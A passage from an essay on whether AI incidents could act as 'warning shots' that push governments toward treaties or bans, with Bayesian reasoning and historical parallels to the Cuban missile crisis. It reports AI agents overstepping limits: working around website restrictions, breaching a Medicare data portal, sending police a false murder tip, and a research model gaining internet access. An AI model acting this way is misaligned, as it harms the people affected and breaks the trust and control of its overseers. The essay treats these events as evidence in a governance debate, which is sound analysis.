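An event three times as likely in the deadly case (r = 3) would cut the figure to about 32 percent, a level that ordinary intelligence gathering might provide. So a warning could matter a great deal without being conclusive. But if sceptics and believers both expected the event, r is close to 1 and the leader has learned almost nothing. A leader who starts at 1 percent would not stop until r reached about 5, even if he had complete confidence in his rival.

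*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption of a sudden jump from apparent safety to disaster looks weaker, because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven and progress may be slower than people feared. An AI could then attempt something alarming before it was competent enough to succeed, which would serve as a warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that preparation would make a warning more useful. They point out that after terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States in September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein used the attacks as a reason to invade Iraq. The invasion is an unattractive model, but the Cuban missile crisis supports the same point, since the test ban came from proposals that officials had already written. This is a good reason to publish draft treaties years before governments are willing to sign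 them.

### The alarms of 2026

Miotti, who runs ControlAI, describes the nearest thing to a demonstration so far in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could break into computer systems. By Miotti's account, the head of the US National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. President Trump then set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic had to disable both models for a time.

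The American government was alarmed, but it responded to the danger of foreigners having the model, much as Roosevelt and Churchill had responded to the bomb. This shows that Washington can act quickly on AI, but it is weak evidence that it would stop developing AI, since officials who see a model as a powerful weapon have a reason to want the next one.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. In July one Claude model sent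 Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

These cases weaken the old reply that AIs misbehave only in contrived tests. But they are small, and both companies disclosed them after the fact. A sceptic would expect badly supervised software to behave this way, so r in the calculation above is probably not much more than 1.

Criminals and hostile governments are causing more obvious harm. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It said the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to attribute this sort of warning to misuse, and the natural response is better security, probably with the help of AI.

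OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause shows that a leading company can halt its most important work at short notice, which some people had doubted. But OpenAI began and ended the pause on its own, resuming with stronger controls in place. Its rivals made no promise to wait, and a long halt would be a much bigger sacrifice.

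In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and Casar has since said his priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill matters mostly as a ready proposal that a future crisis might make popular.

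In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Neither man proposed limiting AI training, and no major government has offered anything on AI as radical as the Baruch Plan.

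Support for an outright ban comes mostly from people who no longer hold power. Miotti lists a former American national security adviser, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former adviser to Trump among those who called for a prohibition in 2025. Browne signed the same call and was retiring from the House of Lords when he wrote his article. Their support still shows that people with long experience of nuclear weapons can come to fear superintelligence without seeing it kill anyone. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also called for binding limits, up to a ban, but neither country leads the race to build superintelligence.

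The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and each knew that the other was frightened. No AI incident has yet had that effect on the leaders of the United States and China.
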